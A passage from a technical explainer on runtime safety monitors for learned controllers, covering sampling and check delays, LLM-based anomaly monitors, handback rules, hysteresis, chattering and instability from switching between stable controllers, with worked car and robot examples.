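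Assuming the longest possible delay is safe for the car, because braking early doesn't reduce its margin, but it isn't always safe for a machine that has to balance. A two-wheeled robot that overestimates its delay corrects for a lean it has not reached yet.

Stored commands also predict only the machine's own motion, so they don't help if a car ahead suddenly brakes.

### What can happen between checks

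The safety proof for a barrier condition requires the condition to hold at every moment, but a computer checks it only at intervals and keeps its command constant in between. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that meeting the condition only at those instants does not guarantee safety.

Suppose the filter lets the margin h fall at up to 20h per second. At 20 m/s and 26 m from the obstacle, the car has a margin of 1 m. Holding speed reduces the margin at 20 m/s, exactly the permitted rate, so the filter allows it. If the next check comes 0.1 s later, the margin is already −1 m.

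One remedy is again to add a margin for the largest error that can build up between checks. A larger margin requires stronger action from the controller, so the 2021 paper looks for the smallest possible margins. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the value of h at the start and end of each sampling period instead of limiting its rate of change. It adds a fixed margin, proportional to the length of the period, to rule out a violation in between.

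*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations. It proves that if the error from holding commands is small enough, the system stays inside a slightly enlarged version of the safe set, and it recommends fast sampling to keep the error small. For the car, even a 10 cm violation is a collision, so the designer would have to end the safe set some distance before the obstacle.

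Singletary and colleagues tested how the time between checks affected a simulated Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point using only noisy sensor data. With the ordinary barrier condition, the Segway stayed in bounds at 40 checks per second, but it went out of bounds at 20 checks per second and with an input delay of 30 ms. A stricter condition that allowed for the time between checks and the sensor error kept it in bounds. These were individual simulations, so they don't give failure rates, but they show that a few hundredths of a second can matter for an unstable machine.

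The interval between checks can vary. A car 200 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s could accelerate at 3 m/s² for 4.7 s before it became unrecoverable, so a monitor that considered only this obstacle could wait almost that long between checks. At 27 m and the same speed, the monitor has to check every 0.1 s.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to choose both its command and the time until the next one. A monitor predicts the state at the end of the chosen interval. If that state is too close to the limit, the monitor substitutes a linear backup controller's command and shortens the interval to the minimum. On a simulated pendulum, the learned policy averaged 0.397 s between commands. The backup controller lost control when run at a constant 0.397 s, because the pendulum falls with a time constant of about 0.26 s. It also lost control of a cart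 with a pole and a simplified quadrotor when run at the learned policy's average interval for each, failing within 1.1 to 2.4 s on average.

The learned policy could average such long intervals because it acted often when the system was in danger and rarely when it was nearly balanced. A delay budget therefore has to include the longest interval that can come just before a danger, not the average interval. The policy also receives no new measurements during an interval, so it can't respond to a push that comes just after one check until the next.

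### When a check runs late

Every delay budget assumes a maximum time for the check. If a check takes longer, the system must still act at the end of the period, and if it keeps following the policy, it executes an unchecked command. A safe design instead defaults to a command that has already been checked whenever a result is late or missing.

Black-box Simplex stores a sequence of safe commands. If a check takes too long, the monitor aborts it and the system carries out the next stored command. Mehmood and colleagues also set time limits for the two controllers and provide a default sequence in case the monitor receives none.

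Late checks can still cause false takeovers. A car at 20 m/s that is 100 m from the obstacle has 75 m of margin, but its stored sequence calls for full braking after the current step, so one late check makes it brake hard for 0.1 s. Gatekeeper can avoid this if it has already certified 3 s of the policy's planned commands, because the car can follow them until the late check finishes.

Whether checks finish in time depends on the system. For seven robots with uncertain positions and velocities, the black-box check took about 1.5 ms on a laptop, or 2 ms when disturbances could act at every step. This was well within the 0.3 s between commands. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it would cover only about 7 s of flight in each 2 s control period, far short of the almost two minutes needed to cross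 the circle. To finish its checks in time, the F-16 monitor would need a faster simulation or many processors working in parallel. Without these, the safety theorem would still hold, but the aircraft would often fall back on their stored commands.

Stored commands don't help if the whole computer stops working. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, designed a system that runs on one processor and recovers by restarting it. In each control period:

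1. The backup controller runs first and writes its command to the actuator buffer, which holds the command the machine will carry out.
2. The task policy computes its own command.
3. The monitor runs last. If it finds the policy's command safe, it overwrites the backup's command.

If the policy or the monitor is late, the backup's command is already in place. Safety then depends only on the backup running on time, which an operating system crash could prevent. A hardware timer called a watchdog handles such a crash. The software must reset the timer after confirming that the backup has finished. Otherwise, the watchdog restarts the computer, which reloads all its software from read-only memory and reruns the safety tasks that had not finished.

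The machine stays safe only if the restart and the rerun of the backup both finish before the backup's deadline. Suppose the deadline is 100 ms, the backup normally finishes within 20 ms, and a restart takes 50 ms. The watchdog fires just after 20 ms, the computer is ready at about 70 ms, and the backup finishes at about 90 ms. If a restart took 70 ms, the backup would finish at about 110 ms and miss the deadline.

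Abdi and colleagues show that even an instant restart can cause a missed deadline, because it discards the partial work of every unfinished task. In their example, three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 time units and repeat every 3, 8 and 22 units. Without a restart, they all finish on time, but a restart just before time 10 interrupts all three, and the longest misses its deadline at time 22.

The design assumes that a fault stops the backup and the monitor from producing output but never makes them produce wrong output. It also assumes that faults don't corrupt sensor readings and that restarts are not too close together. Abdi and colleagues compared ways of scheduling the tasks in a simulator, not on a physical machine, and their results concern deadlines.

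### Monitors that take seconds

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. Some of the monitors it covers respond in under 100 ms, but it notes that diagnosing failures to understand the meaning of a scene requires slower reasoning.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast and a slow monitor. The fast monitor turns a description of the current scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of normal operation. If it finds no close match, it raises an alarm, and the slow monitor, a large language model, starts to work out whether the anomaly is dangerous and what to do. For example, a drone about to land might detect another drone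 already on the landing pad.

The planner computes one recovery path to each safe region, such as a parking lot or a field, and requires all the paths to be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part while the language model runs, so it can still reach every region when the answer arrives. If the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone returns to its task.

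The planner usually slows the drone while it waits, and the same approach works for the car. Suppose the slow monitor takes 1.5 s and the brakes act at once. A car that holds 20 m/s while it waits needs 55 m to be able to stop. If it brakes at 4 m/s² while it waits, it needs only 37.8 m. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has slowed by 6 m/s.

In 500 simulated scenarios with an assumed latency of 1.5 s, the drone always reached the region the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallback paths but ignored the latency succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a recovery path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

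The 100% depends on the language model answering within the time assumed. Sinha and colleagues also measured the time on a drone's onboard computer:

| Component | Average time | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the recovery paths | 0.023 s | 0.5 m |
| Fast monitor, including object detection | 0.053 s | 1.1 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step, over the network | 3.1 s | 62 m |
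| GPT-4, reasoning step by step, over the network | 18.9 s | 378 m |

Both language models took longer on average than the 1.5 s used in the simulation, and the guarantee requires an upper limit on response time, not an average. For GPT-3.5, three standard deviations above the average is 5.7 s. This exceeds the simulated planner's 4 s horizon, which the method requires to be longer than K. Newer models may answer faster, but network delays have no firm upper limit, so the design also needs a default region in case no answer arrives.

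The theorem also doesn't cover whether the answer is right. In a text-based test on unusual scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 recognized 65% of the dangerous scenes when it answered at once. Step-by-step reasoning took longer but increased this to 89%, so about one in nine dangerous scenes would still have been missed. With reasoning, it also raised a false alarm on 10% of the harmless scenes.

False alarms from the fast monitor do less harm because they only start the slow one. In the text-based tests, the researchers set its threshold so that about 5% of normal scenes triggered it. At 20 checks per second, that rate would produce one false alarm per second on average, and the drone would spend much of its time waiting for the slow monitor.

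### A robot that needed more than one step of prediction

The one-step check is enough when the model is exact, but a real robot has to switch earlier. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Their wheeled sidewalk delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path and received a new command every 50 ms.

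The robot had two backup controllers, both of which steered toward a point farther along the path. One drove at 1.0 m/s and could recover from more states, and the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually returned to the path sooner. Before deployment, the researchers computed which states each backup could recover from for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During operation, the monitor estimated the curvature of the path ahead, predicted the robot's state under the policy's command, and checked whether at least one backup could recover from that state. If neither could, a backup took over.

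The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations they used to compute the recoverable sets. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of four configurations, which used either backup alone or both together, and reversed the policy's steering for 3 s in each run. With one step of prediction, the robot stayed within 1 m of the path in every run, and its largest deviation was 0.98 m. On average, the monitor switched when the robot was 0.39 to 0.44 m from the path, and the robot drifted farther before it turned back.

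They then used a more realistic simulator, Gazebo, with wheel slip, sensor noise and position updates only once per second. They also drove the real robot around circles with radii of 5, 2 and 1.1 m and injected faults at random times. The table gives the largest deviation from the path. Each Gazebo value comes from 30 runs on a 5 m-radius circle. The last column gives the number of takeovers on the real robot, with all backups combined.

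| Steps predicted | Gazebo, fast backup | Gazebo, slow backup | Robot, fast backup | Robot, slow backup | Robot, both backups | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 1.94 m | 9.46 m | 11.44 m | 10.82 m | 27 in 48 takeovers |
| 5 (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 1.09 m | 2.31 m | 1.69 m | 1.96 m | 36 in 58 |
| 10 (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 0.70 m | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 |
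| 15 (0.75 s) | 0.46 m | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0.57 m | 0.58 m | 0 in 70 |

Ten steps were enough in Gazebo, including on a winding path, where the largest deviation in ten runs with both backups was 0.89 m. On the real robot, ten steps were enough with either backup alone but not with both, because violations occurred when the monitor switched straight to the fast backup during a takeover. Only 15 steps kept the robot within 1 m in every condition, but 70 takeovers without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

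Predicting further ahead adds a safety margin by making the monitor switch earlier, but it differs from the delay prediction described earlier. With a one-step prediction, the backup always starts from a state that passed the previous check. With 15 steps, the previous check tested a state about 0.75 s ahead, so the backup may start from a state the monitor never tested. The induction argument therefore doesn't cover the longer horizon, which the researchers chose by experiment. They suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the advance computation, so that a proof can replace the tuning.

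In the last test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban track. The monitor predicted 12 steps ahead, compared with the 10 steps that had failed and the 15 that had worked on the circles. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the backup acted about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. The researchers left out takeovers at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to jumps in the planned path. On a circle, a similar jump during replanning had caused a false takeover that lasted one control period.

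The check added little to the delay. Over 81,749 control periods, it took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms, about 8% of the period. At 1.5 m/s, the robot moves 6 mm in 4.13 ms. A faster computer would therefore have done little to shorten the 0.75 s horizon, which mostly compensated for slip, lag and sensing errors that the model left out. However, 4.13 ms is 147 times the average and only the longest time observed, so the true worst case may be longer. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis. They also ran the check on an Intel Core i7, so its speed on the small processors common in embedded systems has yet to be measured.

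## Handing control back: hysteresis and chattering

In the original Simplex design, if the task policy proposed an unrecoverable command, the backup controller took over until a person re-enabled the policy, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This is safe, but if a car's backup controller can only brake, mistaking a shadow for an obstacle would leave the car stopped until someone intervened. Most later designs let the monitor return control to the task policy.

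The obvious rule is to hand control back as soon as the takeover test passes again. Phan and colleagues point out that this is enough for safety, because the test keeps running after the handback. But the policy has not changed, so if its command depends only on the state, it will propose the same command in the same state, and the backup will have to take over again.

Each extra takeover is also another chance for a problem the proof leaves out, such as a late check or a slow brake. If one takeover in 1,000 comes too late, the risk that at least one does is 0.1% with a single takeover and about 9.5% with 100.

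### Chattering in the braking example

Suppose the monitor tests the car's margin, d − v²/16, which assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². This figure is deliberately conservative, and on this road the brakes deliver 9 m/s². The car is 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so its margin is zero and the backup takes over.

Under braking at a rate b, the margin changes at −v + vb/8. For b = 9 that is v/8, so at 20 m/s the margin grows at 2.5 m/s. The margin becomes positive at once, and the monitor returns control to the policy. The policy still holds speed constant, which shrinks the margin at 20 m/s, so the backup takes over again. This rapid repeated switching is called chattering.

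A monitor that checks every 0.1 s still chatters, but it switches less often than a faster one. If it takes over at 26 m and 20 m/s, it hands control back to the task policy four times in the next 2.3 s, for one step each time.

In this example, uninterrupted braking at 9 m/s² would stop the car 2.8 m short of the obstacle. With instant switching, the policy uses up those 2.8 m, and the car stops at the obstacle without crashing.

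If the brakes delivered only 7 m/s², the margin would keep shrinking under braking, so the monitor would never hand control back and the car would crash. Chattering therefore occurs with cautious models, so safe designs are prone to it.

### Sliding motion and Zeno behavior

With instant switching, the margin can neither grow nor shrink, because the backup pushes it up from zero and the policy pushes it back down. Let f be the share of time that the car brakes. The margin stays at zero if

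f · v/8 = (1 − f) · v

which gives f = 8/9. The car brakes at 9 m/s² for 8/9 of the time, an average of 8 m/s². It moves along the boundary of the set that the monitor tests as if a third controller were braking at exactly 8 m/s². This is called sliding motion.

Zeno behavior means infinitely many switches in a finite time. It occurs at every moment of ideal sliding, but it can also build up gradually. Suppose the monitor hands control back once the car's distance to the obstacle is 10% more than the assumed braking distance. Each cycle of braking and holding speed then slows the car to 73% of its previous speed, and each cycle lasts 73% as long as the one before. The cycles last 0.70 s, 0.51 s, 0.37 s and so on, for a total of 2.55 s, so the car comes to rest at the obstacle after infinitely many switches, much as a bouncing ball comes to rest after ever shorter bounces.

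A real monitor can't switch controllers infinitely many times in a finite period, because it checks only at intervals. But a mathematical model with this property, called Zeno behavior, doesn't define what happens after the switches pile up, and a simulation that steps from one switch to the next never gets past that point.

### Two thresholds

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for handback than for takeover. If the backup takes over at a margin of zero, the monitor might wait for a margin of w before it hands control back. Suppose the backup raises the margin at a rate r and the policy lowers it at a rate q. One full cycle then lasts

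w/r + w/q

For the car at 20 m/s, r is 2.5 m/s and q is 20 m/s, so a 1 m band gives a cycle of about 0.45 s.

Both rates change as the car slows. Braking at 9 m/s² from speed v₀ to speed v raises the margin by (v₀² − v²)/144, or 2.8 m for a full stop from 20 m/s. The table uses this exact formula and assumes instant switching.

| Width of the band | Handbacks before the car stops | First stay in the backup | Policy's first turn | Distance left at the stop |
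|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 27 | 0.04 s | 0.005 s | 0.08 m |
| 0.5 m | 5 | 0.21 s | 0.03 s | 0.28 m |
| 1 m | 2 | 0.44 s | 0.06 s | 0.78 m |
| 2 m | 1 | 1.05 s | 0.19 s | 0.78 m |
| 3 m | 0 | Until the stop | None | 2.78 m |

The band also has to be wider than the sensor noise. If the measured distance jumps by up to 0.5 m either way, a band of just over 1 m stops noise alone from causing a switch.

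A wider band reduces performance because the backup acts for longer, and if the band is too wide, the policy never regains control. With a 3 m band, a backup that only brakes stops the car with a margin of 2.8 m and keeps it there, even if the policy could have reversed and taken another road. If the brakes deliver exactly 8 m/s², the margin doesn't grow at all under braking, so the policy can't regain control with a band of any width.

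Phan and colleagues avoided this trap in simulations of a rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The backup controller brakes to a stop, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading, and drives that way until the handback condition holds.

### Looking several steps ahead

Phan and colleagues propose two handback rules. Under the first, the monitor simulates the task policy from the current state for T steps and hands control back only if no takeover would occur in that time. Under the second, the monitor hands control back once the state is at least a distance ε from the region where takeovers occur.

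The simulation rule accounts for how the policy would behave. Suppose T covers 1 s and the car has just begun braking at 25 m and 20 m/s. If the policy would still hold its speed, the rule returns control only when the car has slowed to 2.7 m/s. If the policy has recognized the obstacle and would brake at 6 m/s², it regains control at about 11 m/s. The simulated policy may differ from the real one, but a wrong prediction leads to another takeover, not a crash, as long as the takeover test is sound.

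The rover used the distance rule, in the form

nearest obstacle ≥ m · v_max · Δt + d_safe + v_max²/(2a) + e

where Δt is the control period, d_safe is the clearance the rover must keep, and e allows for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. With m = 5, the rover regained control when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup took over at 0.41 m. The policy therefore kept control for at least four steps after each handback. The rule assumes top speed even when the rover is standing still, which makes it simple but cautious. For a car with a top speed of 30 m/s, the same formula without the last allowance and the clearance would require 71 m of free road.

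Phan and colleagues report that the system's behavior was not very sensitive to T or ε. They also describe another group's earlier rule, which hands control back only if the system would stay safe for the next two steps under any controller. That rule is more cautious because it doesn't account for what the policy is likely to do.

Mehmood and colleagues used a similar idea for groups of robots. The policy regains control only when every barrier function exceeds m times the one-step allowance used as the takeover threshold, with m greater than 1. They state that no takeover can then occur for at least m steps. This is only roughly right for the car. At 20 m/s, the allowance is 2.75 m, so with m = 5 the policy regains control at a margin of 13.75 m. If it then accelerates at 3 m/s², the allowance grows with the speed, and the backup takes over after four steps.

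In their simulation of 15 flocking robots, the backup controlled the robots for an average of 2.5% of the time, and no two robots came too close to each other. The flock settled after about 18 s, compared with 40 s without the monitor. In their simulation of a small power network, the voltage stayed within its limits for the full two seconds, but it jumped whenever control switched. Each time the voltage approached the upper limit, the backup lowered it, which triggered a handback. A handback rule can therefore satisfy its safety condition and still leave the system cycling between the two controllers.

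### Handing back when the controllers agree

While the backup acts, the monitor can also compare the backup's action with the one the policy proposes. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses this comparison to reduce how often a robot interrupts a human supervisor, who serves as the backup.

Their starting point was SafeDAgger, whose second network predicts whether the robot's command would differ too much from the supervisor's. SafeDAgger uses this prediction with the same threshold in both directions, so it often returns control after only a few commands. LazyDAgger changes the handback in two ways:

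1. While the supervisor is in control, the program measures the difference between the supervisor's command and the robot's instead of predicting it.
2. The robot regains control only when this difference falls below a second, lower threshold.

LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's commands during training, so that the robot sees a wider range of states.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as L · C + D, where C is the number of switches (two per takeover), D is the number of supervisor commands, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in commands. Taking over 10 times for 2 commands each gives a burden of 20L + 20, while taking over twice for 10 commands each gives 4L + 20.

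On three simulated robots, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. On two of the three, the supervisor gave more commands with LazyDAgger, so it was the better choice there only if a switch was a greater burden than 4.3 commands on one robot and 7.6 on the other.

Another experiment tested a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with 10 trials per method. The robot no longer learned during these trials, and no noise was added.

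| | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in all trials | 53 | 21 |
| Commands from the supervisor | 34 | 43 |
| Successful trials | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The result supports longer interventions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the second threshold, because the handback rule also used the measured difference instead of the predicted one. In simulation, using the predicted difference instead made the trained robot perform worse on two of the three tasks. Both failures under LazyDAgger's rule happened because the robot didn't request help when it needed it, which a better handback rule can't fix.

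An agreement rule, which returns control only when the policy's proposed action matches the backup's, would prevent the car's chattering. The backup brakes fully while the policy proposes to hold speed, so the two disagree until the car has stopped. But the rule would also withhold control from a policy that had found a safe way to steer around the obstacle, because steering differs from braking.

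### A minimum stay in the backup

A simpler rule keeps the backup in control for a fixed time after each takeover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, let the policy act only if its next state is safe and a time T_d has passed since the takeover. This gives the system time to settle under the backup and allows at most one takeover per T_d, which rules out Zeno behavior. Efimov, Panteley and Loría (2008), in *On Input-to-Output Stability of Switched Nonlinear Systems*, note that limiting the average rate of switching also rules it out, so a system can allow a few quick switches if longer gaps between other switches keep the average low.

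A minimum stay doesn't depend on the danger, so it can be too short or too long. With a minimum stay of 1 s, the car brakes from 20 to 11 m/s and then returns to a policy that still holds its speed constant, which uses up the margin in 0.18 s. If the obstacle had been a shadow that vanished after 0.1 s, the backup would still have braked hard for the full second.

The minimum stay must also apply only to the backup. When the car returns to the policy at 11 m/s, it is 9.5 m from the obstacle. If the policy also had to stay in control for a full second, the car would hit the obstacle at 11 m/s. The usual dwell time in control theory, the minimum time a system must stay in one mode before it may switch again, applies to every mode, so a safety monitor can't use it unchanged.

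### Handing back from an inner set

The monitor can also wait to hand control back until the state is well inside a smaller invariant set, such as the ellipse V ≤ 500 used earlier for the car. If the backup takes over at the edge of the ellipse at 20 m/s and hands control back when V has fallen to 400, it acts for about 0.6 s. The policy can then hold the car's speed for about a second before the state reaches the edge again. If both switches happened at V = 500, the two controllers would chatter.

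Jäger and colleagues used this kind of rule on the sidewalk robot they described in 2026. The monitor hands control back when the robot's state lies inside an ellipse smaller than the recoverable set, scaled by a ratio α. A lower α makes the handback stricter. They chose this rule over a fixed minimum stay, which they consider too cautious.

They tested α at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in simulation and found that it had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed from its path. When the monitor predicted 10 steps ahead, the average deviation under backup control varied across the three values by 0.07 m for the fast backup and 0.002 m for the slow one. They explain that the recoverable set covers the ellipse well, so the takeover edge is not close to the handback edge. The monitor therefore had two separate thresholds even at α = 1. They suggest testing whether α is needed.

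This is weak evidence that extra hysteresis may be unnecessary when the design already leaves a gap. They measured deviation from the path, not the number of switches, which hysteresis is meant to reduce. They also tested a narrow range of α. At α = 0.8, the ellipse is only 11% smaller in each direction than at α = 1.

Repeated takeovers seem to have occurred on the real robot. The researchers injected 5 to 10 faults for each setting. On the 5 m circle with 10 steps of prediction, the monitor took over 25 to 28 times for each choice of backup, or at least 2.5 times per fault on average. With other prediction lengths on the same circle, it took over 5 to 10 times. Some of the extra takeovers may have been false, like the one caused by a jump in the planned path.

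The handback rule may also be responsible. It tests the robot's current state but not the policy's next command, whereas the takeover rule tests the predicted state half a second later. If the robot is inside the ellipse but the policy is about to steer it off the path, the monitor would hand control back and take it away again in alternate control periods. No value of α would prevent this while the robot stayed inside the scaled ellipse, but testing the policy's command before each handback, as Phan and colleagues require, would prevent it.

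Jäger and colleagues prevent chattering between their two backups by letting the monitor switch only to a backup that recovers faster, so it can switch at most once during a recovery.

### Blending the two commands

Blending replaces the switch with a weighted sum of the two commands:

command = (1 − σ) · policy's command + σ · backup's command

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches danger. For the car, suppose σ rises linearly from 0 at a margin of 4.5 m to 1 at a margin of zero. The policy doesn't brake, so the car brakes at 9σ m/s². The margin stops changing when 9σ = 8, which happens at a margin of 0.5 m. The car then brakes steadily at 8 m/s², the same average as when it chattered, but without any switches. However, it starts to brake 4.5 m earlier.

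Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, give a medical reason to avoid abrupt switches. If a pacemaker's two controllers use different heart rates, switching between them can raise the rate suddenly from 65 to 120 beats per minute and make the patient dizzy. They tested blending on a small remote-controlled car, combining the steering of a neural network with that of a conventional lane-following program and using reinforcement learning to choose the weight given to each. The car left its track 60% less often than when the neural network drove alone. This result supports adding a second controller, but it doesn't show that blending is better than switching.

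Blending weakens the safety proof because the induction argument covers only the backup's command, not a mixture. The average of two safe commands can be unsafe; for example, if the policy steers left around a stopped car and the backup steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues note that the two commands can also cancel out, leaving the system stuck at a point that neither controller aims for. Ramakrishna and colleagues limit their method to systems that can tolerate some violations.

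Safety filters can chatter too. According to Jäger and colleagues, small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the filter's constraint on and off, which wears out the actuators.

### Retraining the policy after a takeover

All these rules manage a policy that keeps making the same mistake. Phan and colleagues also try to correct it. While the backup is in control, their system retrains the neural network as follows:

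1. The network proposes a command for the current state, which the system does not carry out.
2. A model simulates one step with that command.
3. The command gets a large penalty if it would have triggered a takeover, and otherwise a reward for performance.
4. The training program adds the result to its stored examples and updates the network.

They ran the rover 10,000 times from random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and controlled the rover for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update. They tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations where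 the network had failed.

The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results don't show how well the correction would work at a new site. Retraining also changes the policy while the machine is operating, and the new version may make different mistakes, though the monitor still protects the machine from them.

Researchers differ on which commands to train on. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup's. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands never did. The first group's training data didn't include the results of their own mistakes, so nothing in it discouraged them. However, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*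 (2022) recommends retraining on the backup's commands, because this needs no simulation and no model of the system. Its design starts with the stored examples from the network's initial training and gradually replaces them with new ones.

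## How switching between two stable controllers can destabilize a system

The handback rules in the last section reduce needless switching, but well-spaced switches can also destabilize a machine. Two controllers that would each bring it to rest alone can drive it further and further from rest when a monitor alternates between them.

### What stability means

A resting point is a state that a system stays in if nothing disturbs it. The resting point is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close forever, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. A small push makes a frictionless pendulum swing a little forever, so hanging straight down is a stable resting point. With friction, the swings die out, so the resting point is asymptotically stable.

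A switched system changes between modes according to a switching rule. For a safety monitor, one mode is the machine under the task policy and the other is the machine under the backup controller. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) distinguishes three problems: whether a system is stable under every switching sequence, whether it is stable under certain useful classes of sequences, and how to construct a sequence that stabilizes it.

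### Two stable modes that diverge together

*Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky's 1995 doctoral thesis at MIT, contains a widely used kind of example. The system has two variables, x and y, and its resting point is x = y = 0.

Mode 1: x′ = −0.1x + y, y′ = −10x − 0.1y

Mode 2: x′ = −0.1x + 10y, y′ = −x − 0.1y

Both modes have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± 3.16i. The imaginary part makes the state circle the origin once every 1.99 s. The negative real part brings the state closer with each turn, to 82% of its previous distance from the origin, so either mode settles if it acts alone.

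Suppose mode 1 is the machine under the task policy, mode 2 is the machine under the backup, and x is the machine's deviation from its intended path. Apart from the small damping term, x moves away from zero when x and y have the same sign and back toward zero when their signs differ. A monitor might follow a plausible rule: let the backup act while the deviation grows, and return control to the task policy while it shrinks. This amounts to using mode 2 when xy is positive and mode 1 when xy is negative. The table shows how the state changes from x = 1, y = 0.

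| Time | Mode during the last quarter turn | State with switching | Distance with switching | Distance, mode 1 alone | Distance, mode 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 s | 1 | (0, −3.01) | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 s | 2 | (−9.05, 0) | 9.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1.49 s | 1 | (0, 27.2) | 27.2 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| 1.99 s | 2 | (82, 0) | 82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Each quarter turn multiplies the state's distance from the origin by about 3, and a full turn multiplies it by 82. In Branicky's ten-second plot of this system, the state starts at (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶) and ends about 7,000 from the origin.

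### Why the switch comes at the wrong moment

Without damping, mode 1 would carry the state around an ellipse 3.16 times as tall as it is wide, and mode 2 would carry it around one 3.16 times as wide as it is tall. If the state starts on the x-axis, the first quarter turn in mode 1 multiplies its distance from the origin by 3.16. Staying in mode 1 for the next quarter turn would undo this growth. But the monitor switches to mode 2 at the point that is farthest from the origin on mode 1's ellipse and closest on mode 2's, so the second quarter turn multiplies the distance by 3.16 again. Damping removes only about 5% per quarter turn, so the distance still grows by a factor of about 3.01 each time.

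A weight on a spring shows the same effect. If the spring is soft while the weight moves out and stiff while it moves back, the weight travels far on the way out and returns fast, so each swing is larger than the last.

Each mode also has its own Lyapunov function, 10x² + y² for mode 1 and x² + 10y² for mode 2. Each function falls steadily while its own mode acts, but it can rise while the other mode acts. In the second quarter turn, mode 2 raises mode 1's function from 9 to 820. Proving that each controller settles on its own therefore doesn't prove that the system settles when it switches between them.

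Fast switching does not cause the instability here, since each mode acts for half a second at a time. *Geometric and asymptotic properties associated with linear switched systems* (2014) notes that examples of this kind can diverge even with a guaranteed minimum time between switches. But if each mode settles on its own, a long enough dwell time in every mode prevents divergence, according to *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021).

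Whether switching destabilizes the system depends on where the state is when the switch happens. Branicky shows that the system settles under the same two modes if mode 1 acts on one side of any straight line through the origin and mode 2 acts on the other. Each mode then acts for half a turn, long enough to reverse the growth it causes, and the state returns to the line at 91% of its previous distance from the origin.

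### Switching that stabilizes

If the monitor uses mode 2 when xy is negative and mode 1 when xy is positive, every quarter turn moves the state closer to the origin instead of farther away. After a full turn, the state is at 0.8% of its starting distance, compared with 82% for either mode alone. In the spring example, this rule makes the spring stiff on the way out and soft on the way back.

The swapped rule can also stabilize modes that are unstable on their own. If the damping terms change sign, each mode alone spirals outward, and its distance from the equilibrium grows by 22% per turn. Under the swapped rule, that distance still falls to 1.2% of its former value each turn.

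Lecture slides from TU Delft describe a system whose stability depends only on the timing of the switches. Both modes are unstable, but the average of their equations is stable. If the system switches fast enough, it behaves approximately like the average, as the chattering car did. The slowest rate that works is about 50 switches per second, or 0.02 s in each mode. If each mode acts for 0.025 s, the state grows almost fourfold per cycle. A minimum stay, which helps against chattering, would cause the divergence here.

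Engineers often use switching laws to stabilize systems such as the inverted pendulum, according to Peet's university lecture on switched systems. Some machines need switching because no continuous controller can bring them to rest. Hespanha's review *“Switching Systems and Control” by Daniel Liberzon* gives the example of many vehicles with fewer actuators than directions of motion. The switching controllers in Liberzon's textbook use a smooth controller almost everywhere and briefly "kick" the machine away from the states where that controller fails.

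Hespanha calls it "exceedingly difficult" to determine whether a system is stable under every switching signal. Testing periodic switching patterns cannot prove such stability in general, because some systems are stable under every periodic switching law but not under arbitrary switching (*Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, 2025).

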